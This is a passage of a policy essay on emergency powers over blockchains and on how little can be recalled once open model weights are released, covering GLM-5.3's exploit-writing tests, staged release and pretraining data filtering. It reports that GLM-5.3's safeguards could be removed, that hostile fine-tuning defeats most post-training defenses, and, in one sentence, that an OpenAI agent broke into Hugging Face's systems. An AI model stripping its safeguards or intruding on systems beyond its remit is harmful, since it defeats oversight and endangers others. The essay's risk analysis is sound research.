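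An intervention is stronger evidence of central control when it would have been unlikely without such control. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks a chain's validators are equally likely to be run by one company or independent. Suppose also that company-run validators would quickly freeze an obvious thief 90% of the time, and independent ones 30% of the time. A quick freeze then raises the probability of company control from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the target is instead a political group, and company-run validators would still freeze it 90% of the time but independent ones only 5%, a quick freeze raises the probability to about 95%. Freezing someone whom many users would defend is therefore much stronger evidence of central control than freezing a hated thief.

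The absence of interventions doesn't prove much about whether a control point exists. Sui's validators had their list for 25 months without publicly using it.

Defenders of these systems correctly reply that broad, contested coordination is different from a key held by one firm. Tether froze $971 million without needing anyone else's consent. THORChain's operators argued, reversed themselves and split almost evenly, which is a poor way to stop a thief but is evidence against one person being in charge. The difference also matters to anyone worried about abuse. A government that wants USDT frozen can approach one company, but to close ether trading on THORChain it would have to win and keep the support of enough operators to carry a vote.

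Any project can say that its validators made a decision, whether or not it's true. Cronos, for example, described its halt as a decision by validator consensus. A vote count can't show whether validators acted independently, because a company that runs 20 of them can cast 20 votes. It helps more to know who owns the validators, who pays them, and whether any of them has ever refused a request and stayed in business. Sui's 90.9% vote to recover the Cetus money could have come from independent validators who found the question easy or from dependent ones who followed someone else's lead. THORChain's 19 to 18 vote is much harder to explain as dependent validators following a lead.

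## When emergency power is legitimate

The attacker who took over two applications on Neutron in September 2026 had won a vote under Neutron's own rules. The Cosmos Hub's validators then overrode their own chain's rules to take some of the money back. Most people would side with the validators, but it is hard to explain why without asking separately whether an intervention worked, whether people accepted it, and whether those who carried it out had the right to do so.

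The answers to the three questions can differ. Most of the stolen money escaped Sonic's freeze. That is a reason to fix the freeze, but it doesn't show that Sonic's operators had no right to try it. Sui's validators recovered the Cetus money with overwhelming support, but critics still denied that the validators had the right to move it. Success is the easiest of the three to measure, so it tends to influence how people answer the other two questions. But keyholders must decide before they know the result, so their right to act can't depend on it.

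### Is acceptance enough?

Buterin (2021), in *The Most Important Scarce Resource is Legitimacy*, defines an outcome as legitimate in a group if its members broadly accept it and do their part, each because they expect the others to do the same. Drivers keep to one side of the road for this reason.

This account explains why someone can hold a key without owning what it controls. Seven people hold the keys to the registry of Ethereum names ending in ".eth", and any four of them could give themselves the best names. If they did, Buterin expects everyone else to set up a new registry with the original owners and point their software to it. Users of the blockchain Steem did something similar in 2020, after the businessman Justin Sun bought the company that held about 20% of the chain's coins. Users had long understood that the company would not vote with those coins. When Sun took control of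 the chain anyway, with the help of coins held at exchanges, users copied it under a new name, Hive, and left out the balances used in the takeover.

The same technical act can be either a rescue or an attack. If most miners refuse certain transactions, they may be carrying out a soft fork or censoring someone, and in Buterin's view only legitimacy distinguishes the two.

However, Buterin's concept describes what people accept, not what they ought to accept. His sources of legitimacy include brute force as well as fairness, good results and participation, and he says something can be legitimate even if you find it horrible.

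People can all go along with something that none of them wants. Suppose each of 100 validators gains 10 from running the same software as the others and 1 from getting the outcome it prefers. All of them privately oppose a fork, but each expects the other 99 to install it. Installing is worth 10 and refusing is worth 1, so all 100 install. If each had expected the others to refuse, all would have refused and gained 11 instead of 10. An observer who saw only the unanimous upgrade would probably think the fork was popular.

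Acceptance also depends on whom you ask and when. Elem and Talmon describe a paradox in which communities demand intervention during a crisis but regard the power to intervene as a back door at other times. A poll taken on the night of a theft could therefore produce the opposite result from one taken six months earlier.

An intervention on a chain with independent validators can last only if enough of them accept it. But someone whose coins they have moved is owed a better reason than that others accepted it.

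### "Code is law"

People who oppose all emergency powers often argue under the slogan "code is law". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who use a blockchain agree to its rules as the software carries them out.
2. Nobody has the authority to set those rules aside.
3. A power that can undo a theft can also undo a lawful payment.
4. So no such power should exist.

Few users have read the rules, which is the obvious objection to the first premise. *In Code(rs) We Trust* (Walch, 2019) points out that many people get their coins through an exchange and may never see the software's license. A defender can reply that people are bound by many contracts they haven't read, and that code at least treats everyone alike. This reply is reasonable for a professional trader, but less so for someone who bought coins through a phone app.

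It is also unclear what "the rules" include. When Sui's validators froze the Cetus thief's account, they used a function for refusing transactions that was already in the software, so the freeze was also code running as written. To object to the freeze, a defender of the rules has to say that users agreed only to rules they could reasonably have known about. That is sensible, but it also supports the DAO's investors, who could hardly have known that its contract would pay a thief repeatedly.

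Some systems give someone the authority to intervene. Tether reserves the right in its terms to freeze tokens, and Arbitrum's constitution gives its council emergency powers. Nobody has such authority over Bitcoin, and nobody had it over Ethereum in 2016. Defenders of intervention sometimes reply that validators don't need authority, because each is free to run any software it likes. That argument justifies refusing to process a payment better than it justifies seizing funds. A shopkeeper can turn a customer away without asking anyone. But if every shopkeeper in town agrees to turn the same man away, they have punished him, and if they then give his belongings to someone else, they have done far more than refuse to serve him.

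Still, people sometimes act rightly without authority. A passerby may break down a door to rescue a child from a burning house, but she should expect to explain herself and perhaps pay for the door. Acting without permission creates such obligations, and most of the interventions in the earlier cases had no settled way to enforce them.

The third premise has evidence behind it. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and World Liberty Financial has blocked $107 million belonging to Justin Sun, according to Elem and Talmon. These look more like sanctions enforcement and a business dispute than rescues from a hack. But issuers such as Tether never promised to freeze only thieves' wallets, so these are uses of a power that was already broad, and they don't show that a narrow one will grow. A key that can only pause withdrawals can't redirect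 anyone's payment. Its holders could remove that limit if they can also change the contract, so the limit is much more reliable when someone else has to approve its removal.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow unless misuse of the power would also do more harm than the thefts it prevents. No blockchain can fully meet the demand anyway, because any blockchain's rules can change.

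A more defensible position is that overriding the rules should be very difficult. If thousands of independent operators have to agree, they may not intervene after a theft, but they also won't help a politician silence an opponent. This is a good argument for Bitcoin's arrangements, but a weaker one for a chain where a few dozen validators already coordinate with each other, because they can intervene whether or not anyone writes rules for doing so.

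### The case for a bounded power

The argument on the other side also has three premises:

1. Some losses are grave and imminent.
2. Ordinary procedures are too slow to prevent them.
3. A limited power can stop the loss and then restore the ordinary order.
4. So a system should have such a power.

Thefts from blockchains are often grave, but the danger isn't always imminent when people intervene. The DAO's attacker could not withdraw anything for 27 days. On Gnosis Chain, the stolen coins had been frozen for weeks before a hard fork moved them. By then the community had a property dispute and enough time to settle it properly. Frozen coins are safe only as long as validators keep the freeze in place, which is a reason to maintain the freeze but not to hurry the decision about who gets the money.

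Ordinary votes are too slow to stop most thefts, and emergency powers can be too slow as well. In a flash-loan attack, the attacker borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a contract and repays it within a single transaction, so no keyholder can step in halfway through. A filter like Linea's might stop the attack, and a freeze might catch the money afterward. Stolen funds can also be recovered without an emergency power. The lending project Euler lost $197 million in March 2023 and had no administrator who could override its contracts, but Elem and Talmon describe how high-pressure negotiation away from the blockchain led to the return of the funds. It would be unwise, though, to count on the next thief being willing to negotiate.

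The third premise is the hardest to satisfy because many interventions don't restore the ordinary order. A temporary pause does, but a seizure leaves the coins with a new holder, and a rollback cancels unrelated payments.

The argument therefore supports a power to freeze assets more strongly than a power to decide who owns them. It also assumes that someone can tell when the emergency begins and will admit when it has ended.

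### Who declares an emergency, and who ends it

Constitutional scholars studied both problems long before blockchains existed. Elem and Talmon draw on this literature to distinguish two legal routes. A legislature can pass a special law for a particular crisis, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the ordinary constitution stays in force. Or the state can declare an emergency and activate powers that are otherwise unavailable. The DAO fork resembled a special law, because developers wrote it in response to one theft, after a month of argument. Arbitrum's Security Council is closer to a declared emergency, because its powers existed before anyone needed them.

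The traditional justification for emergency powers is that their holder will remove the threat and restore the normal order as soon as possible. The classic example is the Roman dictator, whom a consul appointed to deal with a particular crisis for at most six months, so the person who declared the emergency was not the one who received the powers. On a blockchain, the validators or keyholders who decide that there is an emergency are usually also the ones who act on it.

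Defining the emergency by a measurable threshold, such as a sudden fall in a token's price, is one way to avoid relying on their judgment. But an attacker can sometimes cross the threshold on purpose. Someone who can manipulate a price, as the attacker on Cronos did, could set off an automatic halt. MakerDAO, a large lending project now called Sky, once had an emergency shutdown with triggers written into its software. Sky has since retired it. Elem and Talmon list the risk of malicious triggering among the difficulties with such a mechanism.

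The alternative is to let an institution judge whether there is an emergency. This handles unforeseen attacks better, but an institution whose importance depends on emergencies has a reason to find them. An optimistic freeze reduces that risk because the small group that starts it can't extend it alone.

Ending an emergency can be harder than starting one. Israel has repeatedly renewed its general state of emergency since 1948. Elem and Talmon note that other laws may depend on the declaration, so letting it lapse would have consequences far beyond the original danger. Emergency measures in software can also persist. BNB Chain still had its 2022 list of blocked addresses when Bybit looked three years later. Deleting such a list would release any stolen coins it still freezes, so no operator has much reason to propose it. Deciding what happens to the coins therefore helps end the emergency,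 because the list is then no longer needed.

Many constitutions also limit what officials may do during an emergency. Under Polish law, according to a summary that Elem and Talmon cite, emergency measures must be a last resort, rest on powers the law expressly grants, be proportionate, and aim to remove the threat and restore normal life. Arbitrum's seizures were fairly proportionate, since they affected only particular accounts. They fit the requirement for expressly granted powers less well, since the council responded to thefts elsewhere by using its power to change Arbitrum's contracts.

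The comparison with states has a limit. A court can strike down an emergency measure and expect officials to obey, but if a blockchain committee rules that a freeze was wrongful, the validators who imposed it may be the only people who can lift it.

### Conditions that both sides could accept

A strict believer in "code is law" will reject any emergency power. But where one already exists, opponents and supporters have reasons to want the same limits on it.

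Disclosing an emergency power beforehand does the most to make it legitimate. If people can find out who can freeze an account, and when, before they join a chain, they have agreed to that rule as much as to any other, and those who use the power can point to the rule as their authority. But a bad power can be disclosed too, so the power also needs a narrow scope and an expiry date. These limits make it less likely that a tool for stopping thieves will be used on lawful payments, and more believable that the normal rules will return.

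Whoever uses an emergency power should publish their reasons, and someone else should be able to review those reasons and revoke the power. They may have to delay a full explanation if it would reveal an unpatched flaw, as it might have when the Cosmos Hub halted in November 2026, but the delay should have an end date.

Even careful people will occasionally freeze the wrong account. Its owner needs somewhere to appeal, a quick release if the appeal succeeds, and ideally compensation. Without a remedy, an innocent person bears the harm from a measure meant to protect everyone else.

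Finally, people who reject the power should have a way to leave. Buterin suggests in *Proof of Stake* delaying a governance decision by, for example, 90 days so that users can move elsewhere first, and making it easier to fork. That delay is too long for an emergency freeze, but it could apply to the decision to create or widen a freeze power. Users would then have three months to move their money before anyone could use the power on them.

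Cosmos' *ADR 008* (2019), a proposal for an elected emergency team, shows how some of these conditions might work in software. The team could turn off one type of transaction, such as every change to staking, but could not move anyone's coins. Members would have to lock up tokens, which voters could destroy if a member abused the position. Voters could also disband the whole team.

The design is difficult partly because a proposal to disband the team would suspend its power immediately, so an attacker could file one just before a theft. The suggested protection is a large deposit that a malicious proposer would lose. The team's power would also be narrow but have no expiry date, and once the team turned a function off, only a hard fork was expected to turn it back on.

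The table applies the seven conditions to the DAO fork, Sui's recovery of the Cetus money, and the two seizures by Arbitrum's council.

| Condition | DAO fork, 2016 | Sui, 2025 | Arbitrum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure beforehand | No | Only in the code | Yes |
| Narrow scope | Mostly | Yes | In use, but the power itself is broad |
| Expiry | Yes, a single change | No, the freeze function remains | No, the council's power is permanent |
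| Reasons given | Yes | Yes, for the transfer | Yes, the constitution requires them |
| Later review | No | Partly, a vote on the transfer only | Yes, through elections |
| Remedy for those wrongly affected | Partly, through refunds | No published process | Partly, by asking token holders |
| A way to leave | Yes, with coins on both chains | Only afterward | Only afterward |

The conditions are not interchangeable, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. The DAO fork surprised people who had believed that Ethereum would never intervene in this way, but it let them keep their coins on a chain that hadn't. Arbitrum gave its users more warning but less chance to leave, because the council's changes take effect before anyone can withdraw. Warning probably serves most ordinary users better than an exit does, because few of them could make much use of an abandoned chain.

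Remedies are the weakest part of all three. After the Binance theft, Binance had to put a proposal to Arbitrum's token holders to get its coins back. A large exchange can manage that, but someone with $500 in a wrongly frozen account would probably give up.

### Do developers owe a duty to users?

Review and remedies work only if someone is accountable for the decision. Walch argues that the leading developers of a public blockchain should be accountable for their decisions because they resemble fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, who must act carefully and put another person's interests first.

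Walch assesses core developers using four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel found in all fiduciaries. Fiduciaries provide a valuable service that often requires expertise. They need power or property from other people to do it. They might abuse that trust or do the job badly. The people who depend on them can't easily protect themselves, and the market may not protect them either. Core developers maintain software that most coin owners can't evaluate, and in a crisis they make choices that cost some people money. Walch's examples are Bitcoin's split in 2013 and the DAO fork.

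A fiduciary's duty of loyalty would matter most in a case like the DAO's. Walch mentions allegations that some leading developers favored the fork because the attacker had taken their own money. The allegations may be untrue, but a company director with such a stake would normally have to disclose it. Walch also rejects the idea that users need no protection because they can leave. Directors owe duties to shareholders even though shareholders can sell at any time.

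Raina Haque, a law professor, and three co-authors replied in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Blockchain Developers and Fiduciary Duty* (2019). They mainly object that nobody gives developers any power. A company's board can reject a takeover offer that would have made its shareholders richer, and the decision binds them, whereas developers can only publish software that everyone else is free to ignore. Haque and her co-authors think laws on fraud, consumer protection and insider trading are better suited to real misconduct.

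They are right about the formal position, but developers also have a good deal of informal influence. Geth, for example, supported the DAO fork by default. AEI's *Are Bitcoin's Programmers Fiduciaries?* partly sides with Walch because most participants don't understand the code well enough to decide for themselves, which leaves developers with most of the decision-making power.

Walch acknowledges that a broad duty could discourage volunteers, that loyalty would be hard to define when users have opposing interests, and that no developer could afford to compensate all of a blockchain's users. Reyes, another legal scholar, warns that such a duty could have dire consequences for open-source software.

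The argument seems much stronger for people who can act without anyone else's consent, or who hold coins after a seizure. When a group of validator companies moved the Neutron attacker's ATOM into their own multi-signature wallet, they took charge of property that belonged to other people. They seem to owe its owners at least as much as a trustee would, whether or not volunteers who write code owe the same.

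### Tulip Trading v van der Laan

An English case came close to testing whether developers have such duties. Tulip Trading, a company belonging to the computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had stolen the private keys to its bitcoin. It sued fifteen people and an association that it believed controlled several versions of Bitcoin, and asked the court to make them change the software so it could get its coins back. Tulip wanted developers to have a duty to intervene, which goes considerably further than Walch's duty, which would mainly restrain developers who choose to act.

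Justice Falk ruled against Tulip in March 2022, finding no serious issue to try. According to the law firm Ashurst, Falk reasoned that the law imposes no general duty to protect others from harm by third parties, that the number of possible claimants was unlimited, and that developers would have to investigate everyone who said they had lost a key. Falk also called the developers "a fluctuating body of individuals", according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2022). Because the group's membership changes, it is difficult to say who would owe the duty a year later.

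The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in February 2023. Lord Justice Birss reasoned that the developers had arguably taken on the role of making discretionary decisions about other people's property. Rosling King's *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023) quotes his conclusion that Tulip had a realistic argument, although success would require "a significant development of the common law". Any duty the developers owed might even include writing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety.

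Much depended on who actually controls Bitcoin, which nobody had yet proved and a trial would have had to examine. In a passage quoted in Clifford Chance's *Is the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really a myth?* (2023), Birss found much to be said for a fiduciary duty "if the decentralised governance of Bitcoin really is a myth". A trial might also have had to consider what an order against developers could achieve, since moving coins without a key requires a hard fork, and no court could easily make miners and users around the world install one.

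That trial never took place. On March 14, 2024, at the end of a separate trial, Justice Mellor announced that Wright was not, as he had claimed, Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. On April 16, Tulip gave notice that it was dropping its case. In the High Court's *COPA v Wright* (2024), Mellor attributed this to his announcement and to an approaching deadline for disclosing documents. Tulip became liable for the defendants' costs.

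The Court of Appeal had decided only that the duty was arguable, so whether developers owe it remains unsettled in English law. The way the case ended supports Falk's concern about investigating every claim. If the duty had existed, volunteers would have had to decide whether to change Bitcoin's code for a company that no court had found to own the coins.

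## What can still be stopped after model weights are released

An order to return Tulip's bitcoin would have been hard to carry out, but it could have worked if enough miners and users had installed new software. OpenAI could not do anything comparable to withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because the copies on other people's computers would keep working.

The difference can be set out as an argument:

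1. A stolen coin is worth something only while other people recognize it in a shared record.
2. The people who maintain the record can therefore intervene, by changing the record or refusing to process the coin.
3. A copy of a model works without anyone's recognition.
4. So no vote, halt or fork can reach a copy that someone has already downloaded.

### Coins, keys and copies

The first premise applies only until a thief exchanges the coins for cash or goods, because recognition no longer matters after that. This is why thieves hurry. Once Sui's validators had frozen the Cetus money, the thief couldn't spend it. The second premise describes a power that people may fail to use. THORChain's operators could stop ether trading but couldn't agree to keep it stopped.

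Model weights are more like a private key than a coin, because both are information that can be copied, and nobody can take the copies back. But a private key is useful only for a particular account. If the owner moves the coins to a new account before a thief takes them, the stolen key becomes useless. Model weights don't depend on an account, so their developer can't make copies useless in this way.

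Developers can attach a license that forbids some uses, but it works only on people who obey it or whom a court can reach. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe open-weight models as having "no undo button" and cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the license prohibited it.

### Can a copy work without outside help?

The third premise needs more care, because some models depend on things that their users don't control.

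The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of their misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The computing requirement reduces the number of people who can misuse a model on their own, but it doesn't let anyone recall the model. A capable team can also alter a model once and publish the result for people who couldn't have altered it themselves.

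A developer can stop publishing updates, which affects users who depend on them but does little to anyone who is happy with the old version. A copy of a model from 2024 can still do everything it could do in 2024. Its knowledge goes out of date, although a user can make up for some of that by giving it newer documents. Updates are also a weak way to repair a fault. Tse and colleagues note that the provider of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once, while a fix to an open-weight model helps only if the people who built on it choose to install it.

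A model may also need outside services, such as an email account to send emails or a means of payment to buy things for its user. The companies that provide these services can close the user's accounts, much as an exchange can refuse Ben's tokens. Closing an account can stop a particular activity, but only after someone has noticed it, and the user can try another company.

A developer could deliberately make a model depend on its servers. In a split deployment, users download part of the model and the developer hosts the rest, so the model stops working if the developer withdraws its part. Casper and colleagues note that the two parts have to exchange data continually while the model generates output, which slows it down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. They don't count a split deployment as an open-weight release, because users can't run the whole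 model independently, but they suggest it as a possible step towards one.

The third premise is therefore true when someone has a complete copy of a model and the hardware to run it. The conclusion also holds for the copy itself, but people can sometimes stop what its owner is trying to do with it.

### Bittensor

Bittensor, an AI network that runs on a blockchain, looks like a counterexample because its operators have halted it. Participants called miners run AI models or supply other computing services from their own machines. Other participants score the results, and the blockchain records the scores and pays the miners in a token called TAO.

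In July 2024, thieves took about $8 million worth of TAO from the wallets of a number of Bittensor users, using keys they had collected through a tampered version of Bittensor's own software package. The Opentensor Foundation, which ran the computers that added blocks to the chain, put the chain into a "safe mode" in which it kept producing blocks but nobody could make a transaction.

The halt stopped the thieves from moving any more TAO on the chain. The models were on the miners' machines and the blockchain held only the accounts, scores and payments, so the halt did not delete, change or switch off any model. A miner could have kept using a model throughout the halt, but could not have spent the TAO it earned.

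A long halt would have affected Bittensor's users more. Miners pay for hardware and electricity, so many would have stopped serving a network that couldn't pay them. Anyone who reached a model only through Bittensor would then have lost access to it, much as customers do when a provider withdraws a hosted model. But the miners would still have had the model files and could have offered the models elsewhere.

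A vote would have the same limit. TAO holders could decide to stop paying for a model that helped people commit crimes, which might remove the miners' main reason for running it. But this would not affect a miner who was running the model to commit crimes. Putting an AI network on a blockchain gives its operators power over the payments, so they can control the models only to the extent that people run them for the money.

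### What GLM-5.3 can do

How much the lack of a recall matters depends on what the copies can do. The most worrying example so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released in 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and published the results on September 29. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations five months earlier because of its ability to build cyberattacks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the counts:

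| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a working exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Take full control of a program's execution in open-source software, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The gap between the models in the first test is too small to mean much. Even if all 410 attempts were independent, chance would often produce a difference of six successes. The second test is even smaller, but Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, scored zero on it.

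A computer can retry after a failure, so the chance of eventual success can be higher than 12%. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are harder to exploit than others, and a model that has failed nine times on one flaw is likely to fail again. The 50 successes could come from many flaws or from repeated successes on a few.

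Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai's own result on the same benchmark was 54.4%. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so Z.ai's score may include credit for partial progress. Either way, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic also had a researcher direct GLM-5.3 at a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was only one session, and an expert chose the target, but it is more alarming than the 12% because browser makers may already have fixed a known flaw but can't have fixed one nobody has told them about.

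Fasano and colleagues also found that people could remove the model's safeguards.

Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the dangers of open ones. But other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, though the leading models did better. Completing an attack at least once is a generous standard, because it doesn't account for how many attempts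 failed.

No one can remove the ability to write exploits from copies of a model that are already out, but people can make some of those exploits useless. An exploit depends on a particular flaw, so when a browser's maker fixes that flaw and users install the update, every exploit for it stops working on their computers, no matter which model wrote it or where that model is running. Attackers then have to find another flaw or look for people who haven't updated.

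Defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws first. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to Baptista and Chen. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early expert polling suggesting that AI may favor attackers, at least in the short term. Patching is also less useful against other dangers, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, because nobody can protect a whole population overnight.

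### The last point of full control

Zhang notes that a developer can close accounts or update filters for a model it hosts, but has no such powers over copies that other people have downloaded. The developer can still take steps such as warning users or asking a download site to remove a modified version, which Hugging Face did with one version of GLM-5.3. But these steps need other people's cooperation and don't change or delete existing copies.

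This makes testing before release much more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppose a model is worth 100 to its users and has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden danger. If the model is hosted, the provider notices the danger after it has done 50 of harm and withdraws the model, so its users lose the benefit as well. If the weights are public, the users keep the benefit but the harm reaches 1,000. A trial with a limited group costs 2 in delay and reveals the danger, if there is one, 60% of the time. (All the figures are invented.)

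| | Release at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = **92.5** | 0.95 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 − 2 = **92** |
| Open-weight model | 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = **50** | 0.97 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 − 2 = **75** |

The trial doesn't help the hosted model's provider, who can act later anyway, and it slightly lowers the expected value. For the open-weight model, it raises the expected value by 25. Even a trial that revealed only 10% of dangers would raise the open-weight developer's expected value from 50 to 52.5.

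Staged release lets a developer reverse course at any point before it publishes the weights. The developer might begin with a few outside testers, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing has gone badly wrong. Özcan and colleagues recommend making every increase in openness depend on evidence of safety. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models are suitable for full release, yellow ones for restricted or staged release, and red ones for no release until the developer has reduced the danger. If a developer discovers after publishing the weights that a model belongs in the red zone, only others can still take measures against it.

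GLM-5.3 went through a short version of this process. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and said it would release the weights in about two weeks, after security checks. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of staging in practice. Their framework isn't an independent assessment, because Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote it together, with contributions from three Z.ai employees.

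The delay was a real change, but it's hard to see what danger it removed. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users and had built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these controls don't bind anyone with a private copy. The partners were also an odd sample. Security companies are good at finding out what a model can do, but their behavior reveals little about what criminals would do with it. A staged release can prevent harm only if the developer is willing to stop at some stage, or at least change the weights before continuing.

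David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but can't show that it is safe. Developers of open-weight models also have to test what their models could do after someone else retrains them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release. OpenAI trained a version of it for harmful purposes and measured the result. By Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing it could add to the help available to people seeking such knowledge. But other open-weight models scored about as well, which limits how much difference one more could make.

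Before release, a developer has full control over its own model, but another company may publish one that can do the same things. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

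Holding back a dangerous model therefore protects people for only some months. That time can help if people use it to improve defenses. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organizations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. But some of that head start is lost if fixing the vulnerabilities takes longer than the delay.

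### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also limit a model much earlier, by choosing its training data. Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest phase. Later training to refuse dangerous requests leaves that knowledge in place. If the developer removes the dangerous documents before pretraining, someone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it from scratch.

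The evidence favors filtering over defenses added after pretraining. Casper and colleagues report that filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of the later defenses often report similar numbers, but when other researchers attack those defenses, the best of them last only several hundred steps. This comparison is a little unfair because the figures for filtering also come largely from the people who proposed it. Some of them, including O'Brien and Casper, wrote both the leading study of filtering and the review that praises it. But Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from several studies. A plausible reason is that teaching a model a subject should be harder than undoing its tendency to refuse to discuss it.

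Even thousands of training steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that they might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be harder, but nobody knows how much that would slow down a determined person.

Filtering also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for the training itself, lost many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Simple arithmetic explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly removes 5% of the rest. It removes 950 dangerous documents and 49,950 harmless ones, so 98% of what it throws away was safe. (These figures are also invented.)

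Tse and colleagues say that filtering did not reduce performance on *unrelated* tasks, but the harmless documents that a filter removes by mistake are likely to be about subjects close to the dangerous ones. A model trained without them may write software or summarize a contract as well as before, yet be a worse assistant to someone developing a vaccine. A developer can relax a refusal for a trusted customer, but the missing knowledge affects every user. Some researchers are trying to confine chosen abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public release and keep for approved users, but they have shown this only with small models.

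Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked well for removing whole areas of science, but poorly for removing very narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It apparently had little effect on gpt-oss, though developers publish so few details of their filters that it's hard to tell why. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers.

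Filtering the pretraining data probably wouldn't have done much about GLM-5.3. Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and then trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this training included practice finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The new ability therefore seems to have come mostly from practice after pretraining, which a pretraining filter doesn't affect. Z.ai could have left out the practice, but it wanted a model that could find flaws so that people could repair them. Attackers look for the same flaws, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security among the unsolved problems for filtering.

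### The case for copies that nobody can recall

The inability to recall a model also protects people who use it for good reasons. Vonk, who often recommends running models at home, points out that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. A clinic that uses a hosted model to translate for its patients can lose it if the provider goes out of business, leaves the country or changes its terms. If the clinic has its own copy, it can keep translating in all of these cases, and also when its internet connection fails.

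A company that can withdraw a model from criminals can also withdraw it from a competitor or a government's critics. Opponents of emergency powers make the same complaint about blockchains. Supporters of open weights can make it more strongly than Bitcoin's supporters can, because a copy of the weights works without other users.

Open weights also benefit researchers, who can run the same file years later to check a published result and look inside the model for an explanation. With a hosted model, nobody can repeat an experiment once the provider replaces the model. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model allowed outsiders to do safety research on a system close to the most advanced of its time. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that without the training data and code, other researchers can repeat experiments on the finished model but can't repeat the process that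 made it.

A provider could offer some of this without publishing the weights. It could promise to keep old versions available for ten years, or give researchers supervised access. But a provider in financial trouble or under government orders might break that promise, while users with a copy on their own machines wouldn't have to rely on it.

The benefits don't require every model to be open. The clinic needs a model that translates well, but it has no use for one that can break into browsers. Researchers can also do much of their work with models well behind the most advanced ones, though studying the newest dangers may require more advanced models. Tse and colleagues therefore propose a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and lighter rules for models well below the frontier.

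For the few models near that threshold, timing matters because a release can't be undone. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it a year later, when more people have fixed their software or learned from weaker models what to expect. In the meantime, some small security teams have to work without the model, which was Z.ai's argument for releasing GLM-5.3.

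## Model-hosting platforms as control points

Z.ai could delay the release of GLM-5.3, but once the weights were out, anyone could alter them and publish the result. People usually publish on Hugging Face, a website with more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to the announcement that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy the site (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Neither Z.ai nor Hugging Face's staff can retrieve a downloaded copy, but Hugging Face's staff can make further copies harder to download.

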